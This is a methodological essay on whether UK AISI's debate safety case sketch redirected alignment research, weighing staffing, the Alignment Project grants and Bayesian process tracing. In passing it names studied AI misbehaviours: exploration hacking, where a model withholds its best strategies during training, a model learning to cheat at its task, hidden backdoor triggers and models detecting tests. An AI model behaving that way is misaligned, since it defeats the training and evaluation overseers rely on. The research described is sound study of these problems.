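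A later project is closer to the debate sketch. *A Conceptual Framework for Reasoning about Exploration Hacking*, by Brown, Kirch and colleagues, describes research on exploration hacking in AI debate. Four of the six authors had worked on the 2026 paper, and Jason Brown had given feedback on it. The new research is set in debate, so debate remains after a reviewer removes the safety case vocabulary. The question is also broader, because Brown and colleagues treat exploration hacking as one example of an undesired behaviour and analyse how reinforcement learning removes such behaviours in general.

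This move is harder to explain as a continuation of the team's prior agenda. Jang and colleagues listed their next steps as making model organisms that are harder to detect, testing other training methods and models, and searching for conditions in which exploration hacking arises by itself. They didn't mention experiments on debate. The new setting is therefore a more likely case of redirected research than anything in the 2026 paper, though the idea could have come from the sketch, AISI's call for proposals or a supervisor.

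## Changes in team priorities, staffing and funding

Decisions about staff and money are better evidence of changed priorities than wording is. A researcher can add a sketch's vocabulary to a paper in a few minutes, but an institute that hires a complexity theorist to work on stability has to pay her with money it could have spent on someone else. These decisions can still mislead, because an institute can rename a team whose members keep doing the same work, and a researcher can win a grant for a project she had already planned.

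### Which records to collect

| Record | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Dated research agenda | What a team meant to work on | Plans cost little to publish |
| Job advertisement | Which skills a team would pay for | The post may stay empty, or replace someone who left |
| Team list | Who worked on what at a given date | A new team name can cover the same work |
| Grant call | Which problems a funder hoped to support | Applicants can fit existing projects to it |
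| Award list | Who won money, and for which project | It omits what the winners would otherwise have done |

Institutions edit their web pages, so a reviewer needs dated copies. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from February 2026, UK AISI promised to open a second round of its Alignment Project that summer. By August, the fund's overview page, *The Alignment Project*, carried a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. A reviewer who had saved only the February announcement would credit AISI with a round of grants that probably won't take place.

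A funding announcement also doesn't show that the money has been spent. In February AISI described its £27m as available, and later in the year it described the money as awarded. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, the fund normally pays researchers monthly in arrears, after they report on milestones, so much of the money will reach them long after the announcement.

### AISI's teams from 2024 to 2026

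Geoffrey Irving joined AISI in April 2024 as a research director and later became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026 when he was about to leave, he recalls that AISI started a Safety Case Team shortly after he joined. The first sketch AISI helped write came out in November 2024. AISI therefore probably put staff on safety cases before it published a sketch, and the sketches resulted from that decision.

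AISI later split the team into several. Irving says this is because different risks need different kinds of oversight. Developers broadly agree on how people might misuse a model to make biological weapons, and have deployed safeguards that AISI can try to break. When AISI began research on control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that tries to cause it, no developer had defences in place, so researchers had to simulate them before they could attack them. Irving considers alignment an even subtler problem.

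The new structure was probably in place by spring 2025. UK AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes separate teams for safeguards, control and alignment, all hiring. It is undated but refers to AISI's Challenge Fund as recent, and UK AISI's *Grants* lists the fund's opening date as 5 March 2025.

The alignment team published its agenda in the same week as the debate sketch, so the team already existed and the published sketch can't have led to its creation. Drafting the sketch might have contributed, but Irving gives a different reason for the split. AISI also had a general reason to hire, since it thought AI capabilities were advancing much faster than safety measures and, after a year of building evaluations, wanted to do more research on those measures.

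The three teams match the three sketches that AISI staff co-wrote in 2025, on control, safeguards and debate. Irving's division of risks could explain both the teams and the sketches. Alternatively, staff who tried to write all three arguments may have discovered how little the arguments had in common, and AISI may have split the team as a result. An internal note on the reorganisation could settle this if it mentioned problems with a particular draft.

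The May 2025 agenda has the clearest link to the debate sketch, whose authors say their work on it formed the basis of the agenda's alignment section. But the agenda alone doesn't show whether staff changed what they worked on. To test that, a reviewer would need to know how many staff worked on exploration hacking or systematic human error in, say, January 2025 and January 2026, and what the newcomers had worked on before. A job advertisement for a complexity theorist to work on stability would also help, particularly if an earlier advertisement for the same team was only for machine learning engineers.

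### Irving's time and the founding of Resolution

Irving estimates that when he started at AISI, roughly 80% of his technical advising was narrow work on safety cases and 20% was broad advice on subjects from statistics to AI timelines. By the end, 20% was narrow work, now on alignment, and 80% was broad advice across most of AISI's research teams.

If safety cases, alignment and broad advice are three separate topics, the topic distance between the two periods is about 0.76, larger than for the invented team that moved most of its effort to exploration hacking. But most of the change was towards broad advice, which could have happened without a sketch, because an institute's chief scientist has more teams to advise as it grows.

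Some of the remaining change may be relabeling. The debate sketch is both a safety case and alignment research, so Irving could have counted his work on debate under safety cases in 2024 and under alignment in 2026. A reviewer would have to ask him which projects he included in each estimate.

In 2026 Irving left AISI to found Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit first called Sequent. Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts of AISI's alignment team joined him, as did researchers from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory (a mathematical account of how neural networks learn) to alignment. The team hopes to raise an initial $100–150 million and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

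Irving said he left AISI because of his family's move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. The founders of the new organisation started it because they believe that alignment research is progressing too slowly and that AI companies rely too heavily on experiments. They want to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches together and automate much of the work. These reasons do not include closing the gaps in a safety case sketch.

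Part of Resolution's programme resembles the debate sketch. Its founders point out that debate is useless if its safe equilibria exist in theory but practical training can't reach them, and they hope learning theory will help predict where training ends up. The sketch's first key claim requires the agent to have reached such an equilibrium. Work on the sketch may have convinced Irving and Pfau that they needed learning theorists and led them to look for some at Timaeus. One could test this by finding out when they first talked with Timaeus and what they discussed. The Timaeus researchers were already working on learning theory, so the move gave them new colleagues more than a new topic.

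Other parts of the programme are much older than the sketch. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Irving gave obfuscated arguments as an example of an obstacle to oversight methods. He traced the problem to experiments that Beth Barnes ran after he hired her at OpenAI. People debated physics questions before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules, but debaters could still win with obfuscated arguments.

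The departures of Irving and Pfau, two of the sketch's four authors, provide another test. If AISI keeps hiring and funding people to work on debate after they have gone, the sketch or the agenda may have influenced the institute beyond its authors. If AISI drops the subject, the agenda may have been theirs rather than the institute's. That second conclusion would be less secure, since AISI might drop debate simply because nobody is left to supervise the work.

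### How closely the Alignment Project follows the sketch

AISI opened the Alignment Project with more than £15m from governments, companies and philanthropic funders on 30 July 2025, 85 days after it published the debate sketch. By February 2026 the project's funding had reached £27m. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area and Transformer's main backer, spent about $12m on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

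The sketch can't explain why AISI gave grants at all. The institute had already funded 20 projects on the effects of AI on society, and opened the Challenge Fund two months before the sketch came out. The sketch could have influenced which problems the new fund supported. Several questions in the complexity theory part of the call are close to its gaps:

| Gap in the debate sketch | Question in the call |
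|---|---|
| Debate protocols that need less computation | Can a new protocol reduce the computation that the estimator needs? |
| Stability | Is there a better definition of stability, and can an unstable computation become a stable one? |
| Systematic human error | Can the estimator block questions that exploit human bias? |
| Exploration hacking | Can a protocol stop debaters from withholding their best answers? |
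| Honesty in place of correctness | Which formal definition of honesty would weaken the other requirements? |

Some questions take their wording from the prover-estimator paper instead. For example, the call explains that the paper's definition of stability deals with subclaims one after another, which makes the prover's task exponentially harder, and asks for a better definition. The three theorists who corrected the paper in 2026 changed that definition, so they might have come to the problem through the call.

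Much of the call covers AI control, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and a conjecture from ARC, which have little to do with debate. AISI also invited proposals outside its listed problems and directed applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* offers another explanation for the overlap with the sketch. It warns applicants that the amount of detail under each topic doesn't reflect the topic's importance, and that much of the variation reflects "areas we or our collaborators have focused on to date". AISI's prior agenda could therefore explain both the detailed debate questions in the call and the gaps in the sketch, though the sketch may still have sharpened the questions.

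UK AISI also lists seven outside experts who were to guide the fund's research focus. One is Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the sketches on scheming and control, so a different safety case sketch may have influenced the questions on control. Another is the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser. The call cites her work on defending models against hidden triggers.

### Who received the grants

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If all £27m went to those 60, the average grant was £450,000.

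The institutions involved have described at least eight of the projects in public announcements. AISI chose three to illustrate the fund's range. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four more at Canadian universities, each with $165,000 for a year and a possible second year. The eighth is at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany.

The table below sorts the projects by whether their researchers are known to have worked on alignment before and whether the project matches a gap in the debate sketch. A close match means that a good result would directly support one of the sketch's claims, and a loose match means that the project is on a related subject.

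| Grantees | Project | Earlier alignment work | Match with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | "Scientist AI", a system designed to be honest and have few goals of its own | Yes | None (an alternative to debate) |
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Economics of incentives and information applied to AI | None mentioned | None |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | Making the outcome of training more predictable | Yes (Ganguli) | Loose (reaching equilibrium) |
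| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Models that can detect a test | Yes | Loose (exploration hacking) |
| Jin | Game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AI agents | None mentioned | None |
| Kong | Corrective training of deployed models | None mentioned | Close (continued training during deployment) |
| Kahn | Simulated physics data for studying how models learn | None mentioned | None |
| Jiang | Estimating the probability of very rare failures | None mentioned | Loose (high-stakes contexts) |

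Only Linglong Kong's project is a close match. Kong, a statistician at the University of Alberta, will study whether training can correct bad behaviour that appears after deployment. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where he is a fellow, gives the example of a model that learns to cheat at its task. The sketch's third key claim requires continued training to keep the agent's error rate low, and AISI's agenda lists the same subject as an open problem. AISI may therefore have drawn a new researcher to one of the sketch's gaps. Kong's earlier papers and a draft proposal from before May 2025 would show whether he was already turning to this subject.

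The label "none mentioned" doesn't mean that a researcher has done no earlier alignment work. In its announcement, AISI doesn't mention any by Surya Ganguli, a researcher at Stanford, but he is listed as a recipient of an earlier $15.7m Open Philanthropy programme for alignment research on deep learning. A reviewer who relied on AISI's description would have counted him as new to alignment research.

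The Tübingen project shows why matches need a strict rule. According to ELLIS Institute (2026), the work will advance six of the fund's research areas, including model organisms, training dynamics and access to a model's internal mechanisms. If each area counted as a match, this one project would count six times. All three leaders already had research groups that worked on safety, so the project is probably an expansion of their existing work. But the grant pays five researchers to work on it full time for two years. Whether that counts as redirection depends partly on whether the institute hired them for the project or moved them from similar work.

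Eight projects are too few to represent the 60 in the fund. AISI picked its three for variety, which favours unusual fields over debate. Even if all eight had been a random sample, finding one close match would be consistent with anywhere from one to 30 across the fund, at the 95% confidence level. Counting the close matches would require the full award list and a summary of each project.

### Why grants can fund work that was already planned

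Research from other fields suggests that moving scientists to new topics is expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how scientists respond to grant calls on particular topics. He found that even a small change of direction required substantial expected funding. The extra cost may still have been worthwhile, because more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants.

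A typical applicant to the Alignment Project had about a 7.5% chance of winning a grant, and the average grant was £450,000, so an application was worth about £34,000 in expectation. A theorist only has to change direction if she wins, but £34,000 is still a weak reason to prepare a new research programme in advance, so many applicants probably already had a suitable idea. These figures can't be compared directly with Myers's estimates, because medical researchers may have laboratories and equipment that make changing topic harder.

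The fund's rules also favoured people with suitable projects. Applicants had 42 days between the launch and the first deadline. *The Alignment Project*, the official grant notice, welcomes researchers just beginning to explore the subject, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that applicants without evidence of successful work in their field were less likely to succeed. The fund also wouldn't pay for training, because it expected teams to already have the necessary skills. A mathematician could apply existing skills to a new problem under these rules, but someone who needed a year to learn a new method would have struggled to qualify.

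AISI also encouraged researchers it had turned down for two earlier grant programmes to apply to the Alignment Project. A researcher could have resubmitted an unsuccessful March 2025 Challenge Fund proposal in September with a paragraph about the new priorities. If that proposal won, the grant would have made the project possible, but the idea would be older than the published sketch. AISI would have both versions and could compare them.

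For *The art of getting funded*, Laudel (2006) interviewed experimental physicists at German and Australian universities about how they adapted to their funding conditions. Some adaptations changed what the physicists studied and others changed how they presented it to funders, but a list of awards doesn't show which kind occurred.

The Challenge Fund asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This requirement directly addresses whether funding changes what research gets done, but applicants have a reason to claim they need the money. The Alignment Project had no such requirement among its five selection criteria, which were relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver.

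Grant conditions make relabeling harder once the project starts. Grantees report on milestones and can charge salaries only for time they can support with "a full audit trail". These records would show whether someone spent the funded hours on the funded project, but not what other work they gave up to do it or whether they had been planning it for years.

### Comparing funded and unfunded applicants

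The 41 shortlisted teams that AISI didn't fund are the best available evidence of what the 60 winners might have done without their grants. Both groups wanted to work on alignment and wrote proposals that passed the first review. If most of the unfunded teams carry out their projects anyway, the winners would probably have done so too, but if the unfunded teams return to their old subjects, the grants probably changed what the winners worked on.

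A reviewer could measure the share of teams in each group that published on a named gap in the two years before the call and in the two years after the decision. The estimated effect is:

effect = (F₂ − F₁) − (U₂ − U₁)

F₁ and F₂ are the shares of funded teams before and after, and U₁ and U₂ are the corresponding shares of unfunded teams. Subtracting the change among unfunded teams removes any trend that affects both groups equally.

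Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6 of the 60 funded teams had published on a gap before the call and 27 did so afterwards. Among the 41 unfunded teams, the number rose from 4 to 10. The share of teams publishing on a gap rose by 35 percentage points in the funded group and by about 15 in the unfunded group, so the estimated effect is about 20 points. With groups this small, the margin of error would be about 18 points either way, so the real effect could be anywhere from about 2 to 38 points.

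The two groups also differ because reviewers chose the proposals they thought most likely to succeed. Someone who was already turning towards alignment might have written a better proposal, and would have published more on the subject even without a grant. Comparing only the teams that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost could reduce this problem, but it would leave even fewer teams. The fund also probably has no single cut-off score, because proposals had to pass all five criteria and each funder in the coalition could score them in its own way.

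An evaluator would need the names and proposals of all 101 teams, their reviewers' scores, their publications, and any funding they later received elsewhere. Other funding matters because an unfunded team might win a grant from another funder for the same project, which would make AISI's grant appear to have had no effect in the comparison. AISI has most of the application records. It can't simply publish the names of unsuccessful applicants, but it could give an outside evaluator confidential access.

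The selection process could also influence applicants who didn't win grants. Each shortlisted team spent three or four weeks with a research sponsor from AISI, who could help change the scope, objectives and methods of its proposal before the final decision. If a sponsor interested an economist in exploration hacking and she kept working on it after her proposal was rejected, AISI would have redirected her research without funding it. The comparison would count her move as part of the general trend and subtract it. Comparing the first and final versions of each proposal would show some of the sponsors' effect, but only on the applicants' plans.

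The same subtraction would remove much of the debate sketch's own effect, because the call recommended the sketch and applicants in both groups could read it. If 4 of the 6 additional unfunded teams in the example took up a gap because they had read the sketch, the formula would count those teams against the fund, even though the sketch had worked as AISI hoped.

The remaining effect is that of the whole package. The winners received money, and some also received computing resources or advice from AISI's researchers, for projects chosen under a call that the sketch had partly shaped. A 20-point effect could mean that the sketch identified good problems, or that the same people would have worked on any reasonable list of problems for £450,000. Telling these explanations apart would require a similar fund whose call didn't draw on a sketch. Open Philanthropy's earlier programme is a possible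 comparison, but it ran at a different time and attracted different applicants. AISI could get a clearer answer in a future round by randomly giving some interested researchers a call based on a sketch and others a plain list of topics, with the same money available to both groups.

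## Weighing the kinds of evidence together

A project can show several weak signs of influence, such as a citation, a late start and a grant from AISI. Political scientists combine clues about a single case by process tracing, which tests a causal story against the traces it should have left. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) teaches the method with a Sherlock Holmes story, treating the suspects as hypotheses and the clues as evidence.

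### The four standard tests

Collier sorts tests by whether an explanation has to pass them to survive, and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

- A straw in the wind is neither necessary nor sufficient. It makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible.
- A hoop test is necessary but not sufficient. An explanation that fails is ruled out, while one that passes only stays under consideration.
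- A smoking gun is sufficient but not necessary. Finding one confirms the explanation, but not finding one only weakens it somewhat.
- A doubly decisive test is both. Passing it confirms one explanation and eliminates the others.

The table applies these tests to the explanation that a sketch redirected a project.

| Evidence | Test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few or no shared authors | Straw in the wind | Insiders can change course, and outsiders can arrive on their own |
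| A start after the team first saw the sketch | Hoop | A sketch can't prompt a project that had already begun |
| A citation as background or motivation | Straw in the wind | Authors can add one to a finished paper |
| A message from the time that names the sketch as the reason for a switch | Smoking gun | Little else explains it, but few people write one |
| Different content once the vocabulary is gone | Hoop | Without it, the question and method haven't changed |
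| A new post or grant | Straw in the wind | Money can pay for work that someone had already planned |
| A dated earlier plan for a different project | Smoking gun, but a weak one | Teams that carry on as before seldom leave one, though something else may have caused the switch |

The content test is a hoop test, meaning that failing it rules out the claim, only for claims that a sketch changed the research question or method. A sketch can also bring in new people or get the work started earlier without changing its content.

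None of these kinds of evidence is doubly decisive alone. Collier notes that doubly decisive tests are rare in social science, but that several weaker tests can together be as strong. For a sketch, the combination might be a March plan for a different project and a June email in which the researcher says she dropped that project after reading about stability.

The same evidence can be a different kind of test under different assumptions. In the Holmes story, one suspect seems too timid to commit a savage murder. His timidity eliminates him if timid people never commit such murders, but it is only a straw in the wind if they rarely do. Similarly, if nobody outside AISI saw a draft, an outside project that began before publication fails the hoop test for influence. If drafts circulated for months, the early start makes influence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

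A match between later research and a sketch is also stronger evidence of influence when the match is distinctive. Buhl and colleagues list six early ideas for showing that a model hasn't engaged in exploration hacking, which means avoiding high-reward strategies during training. One is to freeze the first debater, keep training the second, and see whether the first debater's reward falls. Many teams might study exploration hacking without having read the sketch, but a team that ran this exact check probably got it from the sketch or its authors.

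Missing evidence needs similar care, because its strength depends on how thorough the search was. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide for evaluators in higher education, gives the example that failing to feel any coins in a pocket is strong evidence that there are none. Similarly, finding no trace of a project before May 2025 in a complete code repository is strong evidence that the project had not started by then. Finding nothing on the web is much weaker evidence, because early work may never have been posted there.

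### Bayes' rule in odds form

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, argue that the four categories are unnecessary because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree. They recommend Bayes' rule, which tells a reviewer how far to change a belief in response to new evidence. With R for redirection and E for a piece of evidence, it says:

odds of R after E = odds of R before E × P(E | R) / P(E | not R)

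Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. P(E | R) is the probability of finding the evidence if the sketch redirected the project, and P(E | not R) is the probability of finding it if the sketch did not. The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the second. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of redirection, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

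The numbers in this example are invented. A reviewer starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 0.25, that a sketch redirected a project on stability. The team cites the sketch, which is 1.5 times as likely if the sketch redirected the project as if it did not. The project also started late enough for the sketch to have prompted it, for which the same ratio is 1.3, and the team shares no authors with the sketch, for which it is 2. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become 0.25 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 2 = 0.975, a probability of about 49%.

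The reviewer then finds a grant proposal, dated two months before the sketch, in which the team planned a different project. The proposal has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the odds to 7.8 and the probability to about 89%. It shifts the odds more than the other three pieces of evidence combined, which have a joint ratio of 3.9.

If the sketch had already described a project as forthcoming, the reviewer might use a ratio of 0.05. Multiplying the original odds of 0.25 by this ratio gives odds of 0.0125, or a probability of about 1%.

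The starting probability makes a large difference:

| Starting probability | With the citation, late date and no shared authors | With the earlier plan as well | With only the "forthcoming" description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 62% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | 1% |
| 50% | 80% | 97% | 5% |

A reader who thinks sketches rarely redirect research could accept every ratio and still seriously doubt that a particular sketch did. Fairfield and Charman suggest giving every explanation the same starting probability, repeating the analysis with different starting probabilities, or reporting only the ratios and letting readers supply their own starting odds. The last option seems best here because nobody has measured how often sketches redirect research.

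Fairfield and Charman also suggest treating evidence as decisive when its ratio is about 1,000. Evidence that strong would move even the reader who started at 5% to 98%. The four pieces of evidence in the example have a combined ratio of only 31.2, so readers can still reasonably disagree.

### Comparing redirection with a specific rival

A safety case sketch can fail to redirect research in several ways. For example, the team may relabel its work or carry on without mentioning the sketch. Fairfield and Charman compare each explanation with specific alternatives, because the same evidence can be strong against one and weak against another.

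Fairfield and Charman illustrate this with Fairfield's study of why Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy for the rich in 2005. She argued that the opposition gave in because the president had publicly linked the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign. Members of the governing coalition told her that resistance from the right had blocked the measure every time they had considered it before. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony about 1,000 times as likely under her explanation as under the rival explanation that Chile's political institutions encouraged consensus, since those institutions hadn't changed. They judged it only about twice as likely under her explanation as under another rival, that the right's wealthy supporters had less at stake by 2005.

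A citation of a sketch can be evidence for or against redirection, depending on the alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of redirected teams cite the sketch, along with 80% of teams that relabel their work and 20% of teams that carry on as before. If a third of the teams that weren't redirected are relabeling, 40% of that group will cite the sketch. The overall ratio is then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, as in the example above. The ratio is 3 if redirected teams are compared only with teams that carry on as before, but 0.75 if they are compared only with teams that relabel, so in the second comparison a citation slightly favours relabeling. A reviewer who mainly suspects relabeling should therefore not count a citation in the sketch's favour.

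The explanations also have to be mutually exclusive, but the outcomes described earlier can overlap. The reviewer can instead define each explanation as what would have happened without the sketch: the same project at the same time, the same project later, a less exact version of it, or no such project. If two of these apply, the reviewer can add the combination as a separate option.

### When ratios can't simply be multiplied

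Multiplying the ratios assumes that each piece of evidence adds new information. For two pieces of evidence, the exact rule is:

P(E₁ and E₂ | R) = P(E₁ | R) × P(E₂ | R and E₁)

The reviewer must ask how likely the second piece of evidence is given the first, under each explanation. Suppose the citation in the example is to AISI's agenda, and the team won a grant that required every applicant to cite it. (This rule is invented, and UK AISI mentions no similar rule in the announcement of its first 60 grants.) Once the reviewer knows about the grant, the citation is certain whether or not the team changed direction, so its likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to 1. If the grant itself is given no weight, the probability falls from 49% to 39%, or from 89% to 84% when the earlier plan is included.

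Less obvious links between pieces of evidence matter too. A team new to debate has usually started working on it recently, whatever brought it to the subject. So once the reviewer has counted the lack of shared authors, the late date may be worth less than 1.3.

Treating related pieces of evidence as independent causes a larger error the more of them there are. Suppose a reviewer collects six signs of influence, including an acknowledgment, a workshop talk and a reference to the agenda, and gives each a likelihood ratio of 2. If the signs are independent, they raise a 20% probability to 94%. If all six followed automatically from one grant, they should count once, which gives 33%. Diligent reviewers can easily make this mistake, because searching more records turns up more consequences of the same grant.

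According to Fairfield and Charman, the order in which a reviewer considers the evidence should not affect the result. A reviewer can therefore check their work by weighing the evidence twice, starting once with the grant and once with the citation. If the results differ, the reviewer has treated the dependence between the two inconsistently.

### The first prover-estimator preprint

The first preprint fails the hoop test for influence from the published sketch, because Pfau had described the protocol before the sketch came out and Buhl and colleagues called it forthcoming. The evidence best supports the view that the preprint's authors continued their earlier agenda without relabeling it.

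A ratio of 0.05 is better than 0 because a draft of the sketch could have prompted a project that the finished version then called forthcoming. This is unlikely, though, because the obfuscated arguments problem and the researchers' work on it were much older than the draft.

The strongest rival explanation is that drafting the sketch sharpened the protocol, perhaps by making the researchers separate what the protocol needs to be useful from what it needs to be safe. Deciding this would require the last draft of the protocol from before anyone started writing the sketch. If that draft already makes the distinction, drafting the sketch can't have produced it, but if the distinction first appears while the sketch was in progress, this explanation becomes much more plausible.

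This case doesn't need a numerical score. Fairfield and Charman expect explicit calculation to add little when all the evidence strongly favours one explanation, as it does here, at least on whether the published sketch prompted the project.

### The three theorists who joined in 2026

The evidence best supports the conclusion that Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun are new people working on an old question, most likely because of the preprint. The strongest alternative explanation is that AISI's agenda or funding call drew them in. Because the evidence is mixed, a calculation is more useful here than for the preprint.

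Suppose the reviewer starts with even odds between a route through the preprint or its authors and a route through AISI's agenda or call. The ratios below are invented, and those above 1 favour the preprint route.

- The three found an error in the proof (2). Someone who came through the agenda might have been more likely to begin with one of its open questions.
- They listed no funding from AISI (1.5). This counts against a grant but says little about the agenda, which anyone could read for free.
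- In their later paper with Brown-Cohen, Li and Xun credited the preprint for the notion of stability (1.2). The ratio is low because theorists cite the source of a definition as a matter of course.
- They changed the definition of stability, which the call had asked researchers to improve (0.7). This favours the call only slightly, because anyone who read the preprint closely would have met the same definition.

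The combined ratio of 2.52 gives about a 72% chance that the preprint led AISI to ask about stability. The other 28% can't all be credited to the sketch, since AISI might have asked without it. If there is an even chance of that, the probability that the sketch was necessary is about 14%.

The first message between one of the three and the original authors would settle the question. It would favour the preprint if it began with a mistake in the proof, or AISI if it began with a question from the call. If the three arrived separately, the first message would be needed for each of them.

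### A grantee who appears to be new to alignment

Linglong Kong, the Alberta statistician with a grant to study corrective training of deployed models, is the clearest case of an apparent newcomer whose project closely matches one of the sketch's gaps. The best supported outcome is again a new person working on an old question, but this time the Alignment Project is the likely cause. The strongest rival explanation is that Kong was already planning this work and the grant paid for it. His last research proposal from before May 2025 would probably show which explanation is right, because if it described corrective training, the grant didn't give him the idea.

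Even a proposal on an unrelated subject would leave it uncertain how much credit the sketch deserves. The fund also supports the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, whose project matches no gap in the debate sketch, so a funded open call can evidently attract people from other fields by itself.

The close match between Kong's project and the gap is therefore more informative than his arrival. But it isn't independent of the grant, because his AISI research sponsor could have suggested addressing the gap while helping to revise the proposal.

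I wouldn't put a number on the sketch's influence on Kong yet. It would depend almost entirely on the starting odds, and the missing proposal could easily outweigh everything else known about the case.

### Does scoring create false precision?

The reviewer chose every number behind a figure such as 89%, although it looks like a measurement. Fairfield and Charman raise this objection to their own method. Social scientists have no clear procedure for turning interviews and documents into probabilities, and the two warn that numbers may only disguise this with "false precision". The method is also slow. Their analysis of the Chilean reform is longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered that reform and three other cases.

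In *Updating Bayesian(s)*, Zaks (2020) goes further and argues that Bayesian process tracing, in its current state, introduces more bias than it corrects. Fairfield, Charman and Andrew Bennett defended the approach in *Understanding Bayesianism*. In a later review, *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett (2022) recalls the political scientist Macartan Humphreys remarking that Bayesian analysis exposes judgments researchers had to make anyway. A reviewer who writes that a citation "suggests" influence has also judged how strong that evidence is, but readers can't see what the reviewer concluded.

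The advantage is clearest when two reviewers disagree. Suppose one gives the earlier plan a ratio of 8, because she thinks 80% of redirected teams would have such a plan on record, compared with 10% of other teams. Her colleague agrees with the 80% but thinks researchers often abandon their plans, so he expects 40% of the other teams to have one too. His ratio is 2, and his final probability is 66%, while hers is 89%.

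They can now investigate the figure they disagree about, which is how often researchers abandon their plans. They could collect proposals written before any sketch existed and count how often the teams went on to do something else. If they had only called the evidence "strong" and "fairly strong", they might not have noticed the disagreement.

The objection is valid for the final percentage, which nobody should quote without the ratios behind it. It is much weaker against the list of ratios, because readers can change an entry and see how the percentage changes. For this example, I would report a range from 66% to 89% and say that most of the uncertainty comes from the earlier plan.

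### What a sketch's authors could record in advance

Much of this uncertainty comes from reconstructing plans years later. Anyone writing a new sketch could avoid some of it by making three dated records before publication.

The first is a list of every project that they or their close collaborators are running or planning. For each one, they would write down the question, the people, the stage it has reached and the result that would count as success. A reviewer needs more than a title to tell whether the question later changed.

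They should also estimate the probability that someone would publish on each gap within two years if the sketch never appeared. Suppose they give five gaps probabilities of 90%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%. They would then expect work on 2.2 of the five without the sketch. If researchers publish on four, that is 1.8 more than predicted.

The field might have grown faster than the authors expected. To check this, they could make the same forecast for five similar problems left out of the sketch. If they again expected work on 2.2 problems and researchers published on three, general growth would explain about 0.8 of the excess, leaving about one gap for the sketch to explain. Authors who want credit have a reason to make low predictions, so someone with no stake in the sketch should make a separate forecast.

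The last record is a list of who saw each draft and when, including people who heard about its contents in talks or calls. It would show the earliest date the sketch could have influenced each person, and which apparent outsiders knew about it in advance.

Some of this would be confidential, especially unpublished ideas. The authors could give the records to an outside evaluator, or publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. For the debate sketch, a list of draft readers would have shown when Brown-Cohen first saw the text he commented on, and whether his protocol already existed by then.
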